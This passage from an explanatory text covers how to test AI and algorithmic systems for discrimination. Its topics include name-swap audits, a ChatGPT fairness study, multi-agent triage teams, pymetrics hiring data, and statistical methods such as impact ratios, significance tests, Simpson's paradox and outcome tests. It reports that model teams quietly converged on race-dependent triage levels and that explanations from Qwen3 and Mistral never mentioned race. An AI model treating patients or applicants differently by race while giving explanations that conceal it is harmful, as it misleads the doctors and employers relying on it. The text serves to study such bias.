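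The evidence that class explains much of the gap is weak. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little relationship between a name's callback rate and the education of the mothers who typically chose it. Kline and colleagues couldn't detect any difference in contact rates between first names of the same race and sex. Neither result rules out a modest effect of class. Kline and colleagues sent only about 1,100 applications under each first name, so the contact rate for a single name has a margin of error of roughly 2.5 percentage points, which is larger than the racial gap in their study. Crabtree and colleagues (2022) point out that few researchers have tested whether names signal anything besides race.

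Comparing DaQuan with Jabari wouldn't fully separate race from class either, because recruiters might recognise one name as Black more often than the other. A tester can state the person's race instead of using a name, but job applications rarely state race, and a system might react differently to a stated race than to a name. It is safer to use many names for each group, check beforehand which groups people associate with them, and report the results for each name.

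### Moving the method to AI

Employers would notice if they received the same résumé under two names. Bertrand and Mullainathan therefore sent each employer different résumés and relied on random assignment to even out the differences. An AI system that doesn't store past applications can assess exactly the same text under both names, as many times as the tester likes. If it favours the first name in b of n pairs and the second name in c of them, then

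gap = (b − c) / n

Suppose a language model screens 1,000 résumés twice, once with a white-sounding name and once with a Black-sounding one. In 60 cases it advances only the version with the white-sounding name, and in 40 cases only the other version. The gap in advancement rates is 2 percentage points, although the model changed its answer in 10 percent of the pairs. Many of those changes may be random, because language models often answer the same question differently. The tester can check by submitting each résumé twice under the same name. If the answer changes in 8 percent of these pairs, most of the changes in the first test were probably random.

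*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) reviews early tests of language models and finds mixed results. For example, Nghiem and colleagues found that models' salary recommendations varied by up to 5 percent between groups. Morehouse and colleagues found that GPT-4 had absorbed stereotypes about gender and occupation, but that these had little effect when it evaluated cover letters.

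### ChatGPT and its users' names

Most of these tests examined how an AI system judges people. Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI instead examined how ChatGPT treated its users. At the time, ChatGPT knew the user's name in about 15 percent of chats. It could learn the name through Memory, a feature that keeps details from earlier chats, or through Custom Instructions, a profile that the user writes.

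The researchers used about 1.1 million requests that ChatGPT Plus subscribers made in late 2023 and early January 2024, after removing personal information. They sorted most of the requests into 66 common tasks, such as writing a story or giving career advice. They had six OpenAI models answer the requests as if the users had different names. They used only the first message of each chat, because a different first answer could have led the user to write a different second message.

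The researchers used a language model, GPT-4o, to compare the answers so that staff didn't have to read private chats. They gave it a request and two answers, without the name used to produce each answer. GPT-4o judged whether giving the first answer to a woman and the second to a man would reflect a harmful stereotype, whether the opposite would, or whether neither would. The researchers hid the names because an earlier version of the test, which revealed them, had labelled almost every difference as harmful. They also ran each comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time, in case GPT-4o favoured one position.

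Even a chatbot that ignored names would sometimes produce a stereotypical pair by chance. One request in the study concerned projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Suppose a share p of the answers to women and a share q of the answers to men are about education. A woman gets the education answer and a man the engineering answer in p(1 − q) of random pairs, and the reverse happens in (1 − p)q of them. Subtracting the second from the first gives

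net rate = p(1 − q) − (1 − p)q = p − q

If half the answers to each group are about education, each kind of pair occurs 25 percent of the time and the net rate is zero. If the shares are 60 percent for women and 50 percent for men, the net rate is 10 percent.

On a random sample of chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1 percent for every model. It was higher for open-ended tasks, especially writing stories, where GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2 percent. The other models stayed below 1 percent on every task. An average over all chats would have hidden the higher rate for stories. The researchers found no significant differences by gender or race in the quality of the answers, including their accuracy and clarity.

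Harmful gender stereotypes were about twice as common when GPT-4o mini, the model that the researchers studied most closely, received the user's name through Memory rather than Custom Instructions. Outside researchers could exactly reproduce only the Custom Instructions set-up, so their tests of that model would probably have understated the problem for people who used Memory.

Eloundou and colleagues also tested four models before reinforcement learning, a late stage of training that rewards preferred answers. Harmful gender stereotypes were roughly 3 to 12 times as common in these earlier versions as in the finished models.

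All these rates depend on GPT-4o's judgement. To check it, the researchers had people rate pairs of answers to requests from public collections of chats. For each racial comparison, half of the raters came from each of the two groups being compared. The table shows how closely GPT-4o's ratings matched the average human ratings.

| Comparison | Correlation | Agreed on the direction |
|---|---|---|
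| Women and men | 0.86 | 90% |
| Asian and white | 0.75 | 68% |
| Black and white | 0.67 | 74% |
| Hispanic and white | 0.34 | 42% |

The gender results are therefore much more trustworthy than the racial ones. GPT-4o generally found fewer harmful stereotypes by race than by gender, but it may have missed some that people would have noticed. Eloundou and colleagues concluded that models from other companies didn't agree with people substantially better than GPT-4o did. Most of their results support this, but Meta's Llama 3.1 405B reached a correlation of 0.69 for the Hispanic comparison, twice GPT-4o's figure, so a different rater might have changed that result.

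The six models are now several generations old, so these rates are weak evidence of how ChatGPT treats people today. The method is still useful to any deployer that stores users' names and can replay their requests.

### Teams of models in an emergency department

Some developers have several language models discuss a case before deciding, in the hope of correcting individual mistakes. But discussion won't necessarily correct a bias that all the models share. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) tested this in *Disparity Laundering*, using 120 real emergency cases. They wrote a short description of each patient and changed only the stated race, so that "a 47-year-old Black male" became "a 47-year-old White male". Other versions said "Hispanic" or "Asian", or didn't mention race.

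Each team had five copies of the same model. The copies first assessed the patient separately, then spent two rounds reading some or all of the others' answers and revising their own. The model then combined the five answers into one decision. The main outcome was the patient's level on the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (immediate resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent). The researchers tested five models, including Llama 3.3 and Google's MedGemma, with four patterns of who could read whose answers, and ran each of the 20 combinations three times.

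In 57 of the 60 runs, the team gave the Black versions more urgent care on average than the white versions. In the other three, the averages were equal. The gaps were small, ranging from 0.02 to 0.07 of a level across the 20 combinations. For example, when all the copies of the model Qwen3 could read one another's answers, the Black version got the more urgent level in 23 of 360 pairs, the white version did in 6, and the two got the same level in the other 331. The average gap was 17/360, or 0.047 of a level.

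The 60 runs aren't 60 independent pieces of evidence, because they all used the same 120 cases and only five models, but their consistency is still striking. Compared with the white versions of the cases, average decisions were also more urgent for the Hispanic versions in 19 of the 20 combinations and for the Asian versions in 18.

One case shows how discussion can hide a disagreement. A man with a history of sudden cardiac arrest had a fever two days after a medical procedure. All five copies of Qwen3 rated the version with a white patient level 3. For the version with a Black patient, three chose level 2 and two chose level 3, but those two switched to level 2 after reading the others' answers. The team was then unanimous on each version, so a doctor who saw only one version would have had no reason to suspect that race had affected the rating.

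Reading the models' explanations wouldn't have helped either. When the researchers asked Qwen3 and Mistral to explain their answers, the models gave the two versions of a case different levels in 62 of 720 pairs. None of the 1,983 explanations behind those decisions mentioned race.

Wang and colleagues also tried several remedies. The gap barely changed when they told the model to ignore race in the final step or removed race from the case description at that step, because the five earlier answers already reflected the patient's race. Warning every copy about stereotypes made the gap larger in 17 of the 20 combinations. They also gave each copy a different version of the patient. When all the copies could read one another's answers, this reduced the gap between those that saw the Black and white versions by 67 to 94 percent.

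The simplest remedy was to remove race from the description before any copy received it. This made the versions identical, so the gap had to be zero, and the decisions were about as accurate as before. Removing race works less well on real medical records, where a patient's address or language may still suggest their race.

### Is faster triage an error?

If race has no bearing on how urgently the man with a fever needed care, he should have received the same level under both descriptions, so at least one decision was wrong. The experiment can't show which. If he belonged at level 2, the team underestimated the white patient's need. If he belonged at level 3, it moved the Black patient ahead of people who needed care just as much.

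Wang and colleagues argue that the disparity is harmful in either direction, because care should depend on what patients need and emergency departments have limited staff. This is a good reason to want the same answer for both versions, but a hospital would still need another basis for deciding whether to make white patients' triage more urgent or Black patients' triage less urgent.

The study contains some evidence on that question. For 60 of the cases, the researchers compared the teams' decisions with the urgency the hospital had recorded. Relative to the record, the models underestimated urgency more often than they overestimated it. Llama's teams, for example, underestimated it in 53 percent of cases and overestimated it in 12 percent. Four of the five models were slightly closer to the record for the Black versions than for the white ones. By that standard, the teams treated white patients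 slightly worse, although the difference was at most 0.03 of a level.

Like a supervisor's rating of an employee, the hospital's record may be biased. In a better test, several experienced doctors would rate each case without knowing the patient's race. If they put the man with a fever at level 2, the hospital should correct the decision for the version that describes him as white.

A hospital could also check what happened to its patients, such as whether they needed intensive care or emergency surgery. These outcomes are an imperfect measure of who needed prompt treatment, because prompt treatment can prevent them.

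Race could also carry some medical information. Sickle-cell disease, for example, is much more common among Black Americans than white Americans, so the same symptoms might justify more urgent care. To test this, a hospital would need to check whether Black patients with the same recorded symptoms turned out to be sicker. The explanations give little support to this idea, since Mistral mentioned race as a risk factor in three cases and the two versions received the same level in all three.

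### Can anyone change race alone?

Critics of these experiments object that it makes little sense to change a person's race and keep everything else the same. If a white applicant had been born Black, she might have attended different schools, lived in a different neighbourhood and faced different treatment in earlier jobs. An invented Black applicant with her exact résumé is therefore not the person she would have been. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann make a related objection to models that treat sex as a separate trait.

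The usual reply is that the experimenter changes a signal of race and does not claim to change race itself. Bertrand and Mullainathan explain in a footnote that their results are technically about "the racial soundingness of names". A tester can replace Emily with Lakisha on a résumé, and if the names are assigned at random, a consistent difference in the results must come from the change of name.

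That narrower finding is enough for many purposes. As Kline and colleagues explain, an employer that lets an applicant's perceived race influence its decision is treating people differently by race. American employment law forbids this, whether the employer dislikes Black applicants or assumes they will be less productive. Employers could still be responding to the class they associate with a name, so a careful tester would describe the result as the effect of those particular names.

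Because every applicant is given the same résumé, the experiment can't measure any disadvantage that affected what real applicants could put on theirs. The result also may not apply to the average Black applicant, because most Black Americans don't have distinctively Black names. Gaddis found that only 19 percent of Black children born in New York between 1994 and 2012 had a first name that was more common among Black mothers than white mothers.

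### Gaps that a name swap can't find

Besides having different names, real users ask about different things, and some write in a dialect or a second language. A name-swap test keeps the rest of the text the same, so it can't detect a chatbot that serves people badly because of how they write.

Suppose a chatbot answers 90 percent of questions correctly when people write in standard English and 75 percent when they write in a dialect, and names don't affect its answers. If 20 percent of one group and 70 percent of another use the dialect, the chatbot is right 87 percent of the time for the first group and 79.5 percent for the second, a gap of 7.5 points. A test that changes only the name would show no gap.

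Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses differences in writing style and subject, and they tested only English. They cite work by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, who found that GPT-4 answered less accurately when a profile described the user as having limited English or little education. Testers can look for such problems by rewriting a question in different dialects, although keeping the meaning constant is harder than when they change only a name. They can also compare how well the chatbot serves different groups of real users, if they know which group each user belongs to.

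Some systems never receive a name or any direct sign of group membership. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied about 4.2 million job applications that pymetrics screened between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games designed to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish staff chosen by the employer from other people who had played the games.

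The games contained no overt information about race, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model. Yet in 10.6 percent of the positions with enough data to test, Black applicants' impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. The researchers didn't test whether the games predicted how well people would do the job, so these gaps don't show that the models wrongly rejected Black applicants.

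A name-swap test would have found nothing, because there was no name to change. It would also have found nothing in the hospital algorithm, which didn't use race but still underestimated how sick Black patients were. Bommasani and colleagues found the gaps in hiring by comparing real applicants' results with the race they reported.

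## Computing a gap and choosing the level at which to compute it

Bommasani and colleagues compared how often real applicants of each race passed pymetrics' screening. A gap in such data can arise by chance, or because the groups applied for different jobs or had different qualifications. An organisation has to examine each of these possibilities before it can tell whether its AI system caused the gap.

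### Impact ratios and significance tests

A small sample can produce a low impact ratio by luck. If a tool gives every applicant a 50 percent chance of advancing and assesses 20 men and 20 women, the ratio will fall below 0.8 about 46 percent of the time.

The usual check is the two-proportion z-test. If s₁ and s₂ are the groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for everyone together, then

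z = (s₁ − s₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

The denominator is the typical size of the gap that chance alone would produce. A z above 1.96 or below −1.96 would arise by chance only about 5 percent of the time, so analysts call it statistically significant. When a tool always gives the same person the same score, the chance variation comes from who happened to apply.

| Applicants in each group | Selection rates | Impact ratio | z |
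|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% and 35% | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 50% and 40% | 0.80 | 1.42 |
| 1,000 | 50% and 40% | 0.80 | 4.49 |
| 20,000 | 50% and 48% | 0.96 | 4.00 |

With 20 applicants in each group, the ratio fails the four-fifths rule, but three more successful women would have closed the gap. With 20,000 in each group, the ratio passes easily, even though the gap is almost certainly not due to chance. The second row is the hiring example from the first section, and its ten-point gap could easily be due to chance. The same gap among ten times as many applicants would be unlikely to arise by chance.

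The ratio measures how large a gap is, and z measures how strong the evidence is that the gap isn't due to chance, so an organisation needs both. A significant gap may be too small to matter. *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly* (2023), a study of hiring models, focuses on the ratio because even minor gaps become significant with thousands of applicants. A gap that isn't significant may still be real. If the true rates are 50 and 40 percent and there are 100 applicants in each group, the z-test will detect the gap only about 30 percent of the time. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) points out that a group of a few people may be too small to provide conclusive evidence, however large the gap is.

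Statisticians criticised the four-fifths rule from early on. *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule* showed that it can often flag a gap between groups with equal chances and miss one between groups with unequal chances. Raghavan and Kim (2026), in *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule*, add that the rule isn't the legal definition of discrimination and that courts have generally refused to treat it as decisive. According to *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022), significance tests have a better legal reputation, partly because they give more consistent results. The National Law Review reports that the EEOC's agenda projected final action in November 2026 on rescinding its guidelines, with effect from January 2027, but the statistical problem will remain either way.

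*AgentFairBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents discriminate, shows how to read a low ratio from a small test. In one hiring test, the model Sonnet selected 50.0 percent of applicants with names associated with white men and 64.6 percent of those with names associated with Black women. The ratio of these rates was 0.774, the only one of 34 ratios below 0.8. The model's scores differed significantly in the same direction, so the gap was probably not due to chance alone. But the test used only 24 invented profiles, chosen deliberately, so it can't show how the model would treat a real pool of applicants.

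### How pooling hides gaps and creates them

An employer with several jobs can compute one gap for all of them or a separate gap for each. The choice can change the answer completely:

| | Black applicants advanced | White applicants advanced | Impact ratio | Size of z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 | 2.8 |
| Job B | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 | 2.8 |
| Both jobs | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 | 0 |

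Each job has a large and significant gap, but the gaps run in opposite directions and cancel out, so the employer's overall figures are equal. White applicants for job A and Black applicants for job B still have a much lower chance of being selected than their competitors.

Pooling can also create a gap that neither job has. Suppose a tool screens people for a warehouse job, where it advances most applicants, and an office job, where it advances few:

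| | Men advanced | Women advanced |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 48 of 80 (60%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Office job | 4 of 20 (20%) | 20 of 80 (25%) |
| Both jobs | 52 of 100 (52%) | 34 of 100 (34%) |

Women do better than men in both jobs but much worse overall, because most women applied for the job that was harder to get. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. A significance test does not protect against it, because the misleading overall gap is statistically significant (pooled z = 2.6).

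One remedy is to calculate how many women would have advanced if all applicants for the same job had the same chance. The tool advanced 62 percent of all applicants for the warehouse job and 24 percent for the office job, so the expected number of women is 12.4 + 19.2, or 31.6. The tool actually advanced 34 women, or 2.4 more. The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test uses this kind of sum to check for a gap across many jobs. The sum can't replace the separate results, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. The tool advanced 10 more Black applicants than expected in job A and 10 fewer in job B, so the sum is zero.

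The pooled gap can still matter. If the office job's cut-off is needlessly strict, it keeps women out of the company even though the tool treats male and female applicants for that job alike. An employer could discover this by asking why the jobs that attract women are harder to get.

### The pymetrics data at two levels

Pymetrics screened applicants for 156 employers, so an analyst can compute gaps across all of pymetrics' applications or for each position. Bommasani and colleagues did both, using 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions. They counted a score above 0.5 as a recommendation. Each position received 2,404 applications on average, so an employer was unlikely to consider further the people pymetrics didn't recommend.

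Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5 percent of applications from Black applicants and 58.3 percent of those from white applicants. The impact ratio is 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. An earlier study by pymetrics' own researchers also combined the positions and found no gap large enough to prompt scrutiny.

The results looked much worse when calculated separately for each position. The researchers tested positions where at least 30 applicants had stated their race. They counted adverse impact only if a group's ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. The last two columns show the results before and after a correction for the number of tests.

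| | Overall selection rate | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |

The 82 positions with adverse impact on Black applicants make up under 5 percent of positions in the data but received 25.9 percent of Black applicants' applications. One likely reason is that the z-test detects gaps more easily in positions with many applicants. Of the Black applicants, 30.7 percent applied to at least one of these positions. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, gives 26 percent as the share of applicants, but that figure is the share of applications.

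If pymetrics had recommended Black and Asian applicants to the affected positions at the same rate as the most successful group, about 41,000 more of their applications would have advanced. That figure measures the size of the gap, not how many of those applicants could have done the job.

Grouping positions by occupation still hid adverse impact in individual positions. Average impact ratios were above 0.8 in almost every occupational group. In computing, for example, the average for Black applicants was 0.81, but 16.7 percent of positions had adverse impact on them. The exception was architecture and engineering, where the average was 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants, based on no more than ten positions each.

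Bommasani and colleagues recommend measuring each position separately, since American guidelines assess one job at a time. That is the right level for deciding whether an employer's selection for a job has adverse impact. The model may be a better level for finding the cause, because several positions can share a model. Pymetrics used 555 models for its 1,746 positions. If one model screens applicants for three small positions, comparing applicants only within each position and then combining the results may reveal a gap that could not be detected in any of the three alone.

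### Correcting for many tests

An analyst who tests 1,000 tools that treat both groups alike should expect about 50 significant gaps by chance. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction limits the share of such false alarms among the results that an analyst reports. It uses p-values, where a p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. The analyst lists the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

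kth p-value ≤ (k / m) × 0.05

The analyst then counts that result and all the ones before it as significant. Suppose five positions have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.300. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so only the first three results count. The fourth would have been significant if it were the only test.

On average, no more than about 5 percent of the results that remain after the correction should be false alarms. Kline and colleagues used the same idea to identify 23 discriminating firms, of which roughly one is probably wrongly included. In the pymetrics data, the correction removed 40 of every 46 positions with apparent adverse impact on Hispanic applicants but well under half of those for Black applicants, so the evidence of adverse impact is much stronger for Black applicants.

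Even after the correction, gaps can look too large in positions with few applicants. Bommasani and colleagues compared each group with whichever group had the highest selection rate in that position, and when there are few applicants, that group may rank highest partly by luck. The researchers also point out that the uncorrected results may matter just as much in law, because a regulator can choose to investigate one suspicious position. The correction doesn't apply to an employer that tests only one job.

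### What the pymetrics results leave open

Race was missing for about 60 percent of the applicants. Some may have declined to answer, but employers decided whether pymetrics could ask, so many of the blanks are probably due to employers' policies. The researchers expect that they undercounted the positions with adverse impact, because they couldn't test positions where few applicants had stated their race. That is reasonable for the count, but the percentage of positions with adverse impact could be too high or too low, because employers that allow the question may differ from those that don't.

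The applicants were sorted into American racial categories, though most of them probably weren't American. Among applicants whose country was known, about 35 percent lived in the United States and 14 percent in India, and the most common city was London. "Asian" therefore covers people applying for jobs in India, where they may be the majority, as well as minorities in Britain and America. A gap between Asian and white applicants could mean something different in each country. The country was missing for more than half of the applicants, which made it harder to separate the results by country.

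The data are also old, covering December 2018 to December 2022, and another company acquired pymetrics in August 2022. The models scored people's behaviour in games, so we can't use their results to estimate how often today's language models produce such gaps when they screen résumés, though the lesson about pooling doesn't depend on the technology.

The study also followed individual applicants across positions, which a comparison of group averages can't do. Pymetrics rejected about 42 percent of applicants to the average position. If the decisions were independent, about 3 percent of people who applied to four positions would have been rejected by all four, but 10 percent were. The models reused each person's game results for up to 330 days, so someone who played badly once could be rejected from several positions.

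When the researchers simulated 939 applicants' results under 495 models, each applicant received recommendations from at least 52 of the models. In the real data, however, some people received no recommendation for any position they applied for.

### Which differences to adjust for

Even within one job, the groups may differ in relevant ways. An analyst can adjust for this by comparing people with the same qualifications, but the result depends on a judgment about which qualifications should count.

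Suppose a tool advances half of the applicants who hold a certain certificate and nobody else. If 60 of 100 white applicants and 30 of 100 Black applicants hold it, the tool advances 30 white and 15 Black applicants, for an impact ratio of 0.5. Among certificate holders, the ratio is 1. If the certificate is a nursing licence and the job is nursing, the second ratio is the better measure of how the tool treats qualified people. If it is a high-school diploma that has little to do with the job, as in *Griggs*, the second ratio leaves out the effect of the diploma requirement, which excludes more Black applicants than white applicants.

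*Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) describes two mistakes in choosing which factors to adjust for. Omitted-variable bias comes from leaving out a relevant factor, which can make a fair decision look unfair. Adjusting for an irrelevant factor causes included-variable bias, which can hide unfairness. A postcode is a difficult case because it may carry some relevant information and also stand in for race.

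Their solution is to adjust for each factor only as far as it predicts the outcome that the decision is meant to serve. For a hiring tool, this would involve three steps:

1. Use all the available information to estimate how likely each applicant is to do the job well.
2. Compare how often the tool advances applicants from different groups who have the same estimated chance.
3. Check how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to affect both the decision and the outcome to change the result.

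The first step uses race and gender if they improve the estimate. For example, women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal records, so a model that omits gender overestimates women's risk and could distort the comparison.

The researchers tried this on 2.2 million pedestrian stops made by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers frisked 44 percent of the white pedestrians they stopped, 57 percent of the Black pedestrians and 58 percent of the Hispanic ones. The legitimate purpose of a frisk is to find weapons, so the researchers estimated each person's chance of carrying one. The table shows how much higher the odds of a frisk were for Black and Hispanic pedestrians than for white ones.

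| What the analysis adjusts for | Odds relative to white pedestrians |
|---|---|
| Nothing | about 1.7 times |
| Nearly everything that officers recorded before the frisk | about 1.2 times |
| The estimated chance of carrying a weapon | about 2 times |
| That chance and the location | 2.0 times (Black), 1.6 times (Hispanic) |

Adjusting for nearly everything in the records removed most of the gap, because the records included reasons such as "furtive movements", which officers noted more often for some groups but barely predicted weapons. Adjusting only for the chance that a pedestrian had a weapon made the gap larger than the raw gap. An estimated 2.7 percent of the white pedestrians carried a weapon, compared with 1.5 percent of the Black and 1.7 percent of the Hispanic pedestrians, so the police had less reason to frisk the Black and Hispanic pedestrians, whom they frisked more often.

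The gap remained even when the researchers assumed that officers had noticed something unrecorded that tripled both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon. They also tested the method on artificial data in which frisks didn't depend directly on race but did depend on poor predictors of weapons. In that data, the true odds of a frisk were 1.6 times as high for Black pedestrians and 1.7 times as high for Hispanic pedestrians. The method produced almost exactly these figures, while the analysis that adjusted for everything showed almost no gap.

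An average over all levels of risk can hide differences between groups, just as an average over jobs can. New York officers frisked low-risk Hispanic pedestrians more often than low-risk Black pedestrians, but frisked high-risk Hispanic pedestrians less often than high-risk Black pedestrians. A deployer should therefore plot each group's selection rate against estimated suitability before reducing the comparison to one number.

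Part of this is easier with AI systems, because a deployer can usually log every input its system received, while a police officer may react to something that no form records. The deployer still has to decide which outcome to measure. Under the guidelines, even a large gap may not count as adverse impact if special recruiting has made the pool of minority or female candidates unusual. For example, an employer that encourages many inexperienced women to apply may lower women's selection rate without treating anyone worse.

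### Outcome tests

The economist Gary Becker proposed another approach, the outcome test, which skips the adjustment and compares how the selected people in each group later fare. If a bank's Black borrowers repay more often than its white borrowers, the bank may be lending only to exceptionally safe Black applicants. The test doesn't require a list of relevant qualifications, which is a great advantage when the analyst can't observe them all.

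But the test can indicate a double standard where there is none. Jung and colleagues imagine a bank that lends to everyone with at least a 90 percent chance of repaying. White applicants have either a 95 or a 50 percent chance, and Black applicants have either a 99 or a 50 percent chance. White borrowers then repay 95 percent of the time and Black borrowers 99 percent, although the bank applied the same rule to both.

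The test fails because it uses the average borrower, while discrimination concerns applicants at the margin, whom the bank only just accepts or rejects. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. It can also arise in medicine. *Assessing racial inequality in COVID-19 testing with Bayesian threshold tests* (2020) notes that infection rates were much higher among Black Americans than white Americans. Even if doctors had tested everyone whose risk exceeded 10 percent, a larger share of Black patients' tests might have come back positive, wrongly suggesting that doctors had tested Black patients too little.

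*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) found signs of this problem in 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina. It proposes an alternative, the threshold test, which estimates both the distribution of risk in each group and the level of risk at which officers decide to search. The test's weakness is that its estimates depend partly on the shape the analyst assumes for the distribution of risk.

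A simpler method combines selection rates with outcomes. In *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel (2024) infer that a lender holds a group to a higher standard if its applicants are approved less often and its borrowers repay more often. If the lender held everyone to the same standard, the group with riskier applicants would normally be approved less often and also repay less often. If a group has only the lower approval rate or only the higher repayment rate, the test is inconclusive and may miss real discrimination.

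The researchers applied this to 2.8 million stops by 56 Californian police agencies in 2022. Being searched is a burden, so the signs of discrimination against a group are that its members are searched more often and that those searches find contraband less often. The researchers found this pattern for Black people at 33 agencies and for Hispanic people at 32, and nearly all the other results were inconclusive. The ordinary outcome test, by contrast, suggested that about a third of the agencies had searched white people on weaker evidence than Black people, which contradicts most other research on police searches.

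The combined test can also be wrong. In a slightly modified version of Jung and colleagues' bank example, half of the white applicants but only 30 percent of the Black applicants are the safer type. Black applicants then get fewer loans and repay more often, so the test indicates discrimination even though the bank applied the same rule to both groups. This happens when a lender can separate good risks from bad ones more clearly in one group than in the other.

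An AI model that predicts better for one group could produce the same false result. Mathematically, the test is reliable if a group's share of the people at each risk level steadily rises or steadily falls as risk increases. A deployer that stores its system's scores can check this roughly by plotting them. Gaebler and Goel found that the condition held approximately in data on loans, law students, criminal defendants and police stops. In simulations based on those data, the test was nearly always right when it gave an answer. The test doesn't measure how large the discrimination is.

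The combined test is inconclusive for the hiring tool in the first section. The tool advances fewer women than men, but 80 percent of the women and 80 percent of the men it advances are suitable. Nobody outside the employers could run the test for pymetrics, because the data don't show how the people the employers hired performed.

### When the recorded outcome is biased

Both risk adjustment and outcome tests need accurate records of what happened. Gaebler and Goel thought police had probably recorded contraband reliably. Supervisors' ratings of employees may be less reliable.

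Suppose a hiring tool holds women to a higher standard, so that 90 percent of the women it advances do the job well, compared with 80 percent of the men. If supervisors give a bad rating to one in six of the women who do well, the recorded success rate for women falls to 75 percent. An outcome test would then suggest that the tool had been too lenient with women. Risk adjustment would also go wrong, because its estimates of who is suitable come from the same ratings.

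An employer can at least work out how much bias it would take to reverse the result. If supervisors wrongly give a bad rating to a share m of the women who do well, and make no other mistakes, then

true success rate = recorded success rate / (1 − m)

With recorded rates of 75 percent for women and 80 percent for men, the true rate for women is higher than the rate for men whenever m is above 6.25 percent. The apparent finding that the tool favours women therefore holds only if supervisors misjudge fewer than one in 16 good female employees, which few employers could guarantee.

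Choosing a better outcome measure helps more than refining the formula for the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault in the hospital algorithm by checking it against blood pressure and laboratory results instead of costs. An employer might use error counts, or scores from assessors who don't know whose work they are marking, although these measures can also be unfair if women get harder assignments.

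Records are also missing for the people a system rejects. Jung and colleagues had to estimate the risk of pedestrians officers didn't frisk using data on those they did, and a lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. The IRS avoids this problem by auditing some returns at random. An employer could similarly interview a small random sample of the applicants its tool would reject, which would show whether the tool turns away more good candidates from one group than from another.

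## Small groups and overlapping groups

A tool can advance men and women at the same rate, and Black and white applicants at the same rate, and still reject most Black women. Researchers call groups defined by two or more attributes, such as Black women, intersectional groups. In *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989), the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw argued that courts missed such groups because they considered race and sex separately.

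In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors* (1976), one of Crenshaw's examples, five Black women sued the company over its seniority rules. General Motors had hired no Black women before 1964, and when it laid off its newest workers in a recession, all the Black women hired after 1970 lost their jobs. The court found no sex discrimination, because the company had hired white women before 1964. It dismissed the race claim and recommended joining it to another race case against the company. The women objected that their complaint was about race and sex together, but the court refused to treat Black women as a separate protected group. Other courts later disagreed, including a federal appeals court in 1980.

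The table shows how a screening tool could produce the same problem:

| | Men advanced | Women advanced | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 60 of 100 (60%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| White applicants | 140 of 400 (35%) | 180 of 400 (45%) | 320 of 800 (40%) |
| Both | 200 of 500 (40%) | 200 of 500 (40%) | 400 of 1,000 (40%) |

The impact ratio is 1 for both sex and race, but Black women advance at a third of the rate of Black men. Gaps rarely cancel out this completely. If the tool advanced 20 percent of Black women and 40 percent of everyone else, the ratio would be 0.9 for women and 0.75 for Black applicants. Both ratios would show a gap, but they would understate the gap for Black women, whose ratio to everyone else is 0.5.

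### The cost of dividing further

New York City's audits combine sex with race, so they would reveal the gap in the table. An employer that also checks age and disability will soon have too few people in some groups to measure outcomes reliably. Two sexes, seven racial groups, five age bands and disability status make 2 × 7 × 5 × 2 = 140 groups. If the tool treats everyone alike and the employer tests each group at the 5 percent level, about seven groups will show a statistically significant gap by chance.

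Small groups also hide real gaps. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap between selection rates s₁ and s₂, an employer needs roughly this many people in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₂(1 − s₂)) / (s₁ − s₂)²

For rates of 50 and 40 percent, the formula gives 385 people in each group, and a slightly more exact version gives 388. Detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many. If the employer also wants no more than a 5 percent chance of even one false alarm across all 140 tests, the 10-point gap requires about 950 people in each group. Comparing a small group with everyone else takes fewer people, about 190 from the small group for a single test, because the rate for everyone else is known precisely.

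Groups defined by several attributes are often very small, even when the full sample is large. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) uses a sample of 5,000 diabetes patients. The sample included 2,689 women, of whom 620 were 80 or older, and only six of those 620 were Hispanic. Nearly half of the 32 groups defined by race, age and sex had fewer than 25 people.

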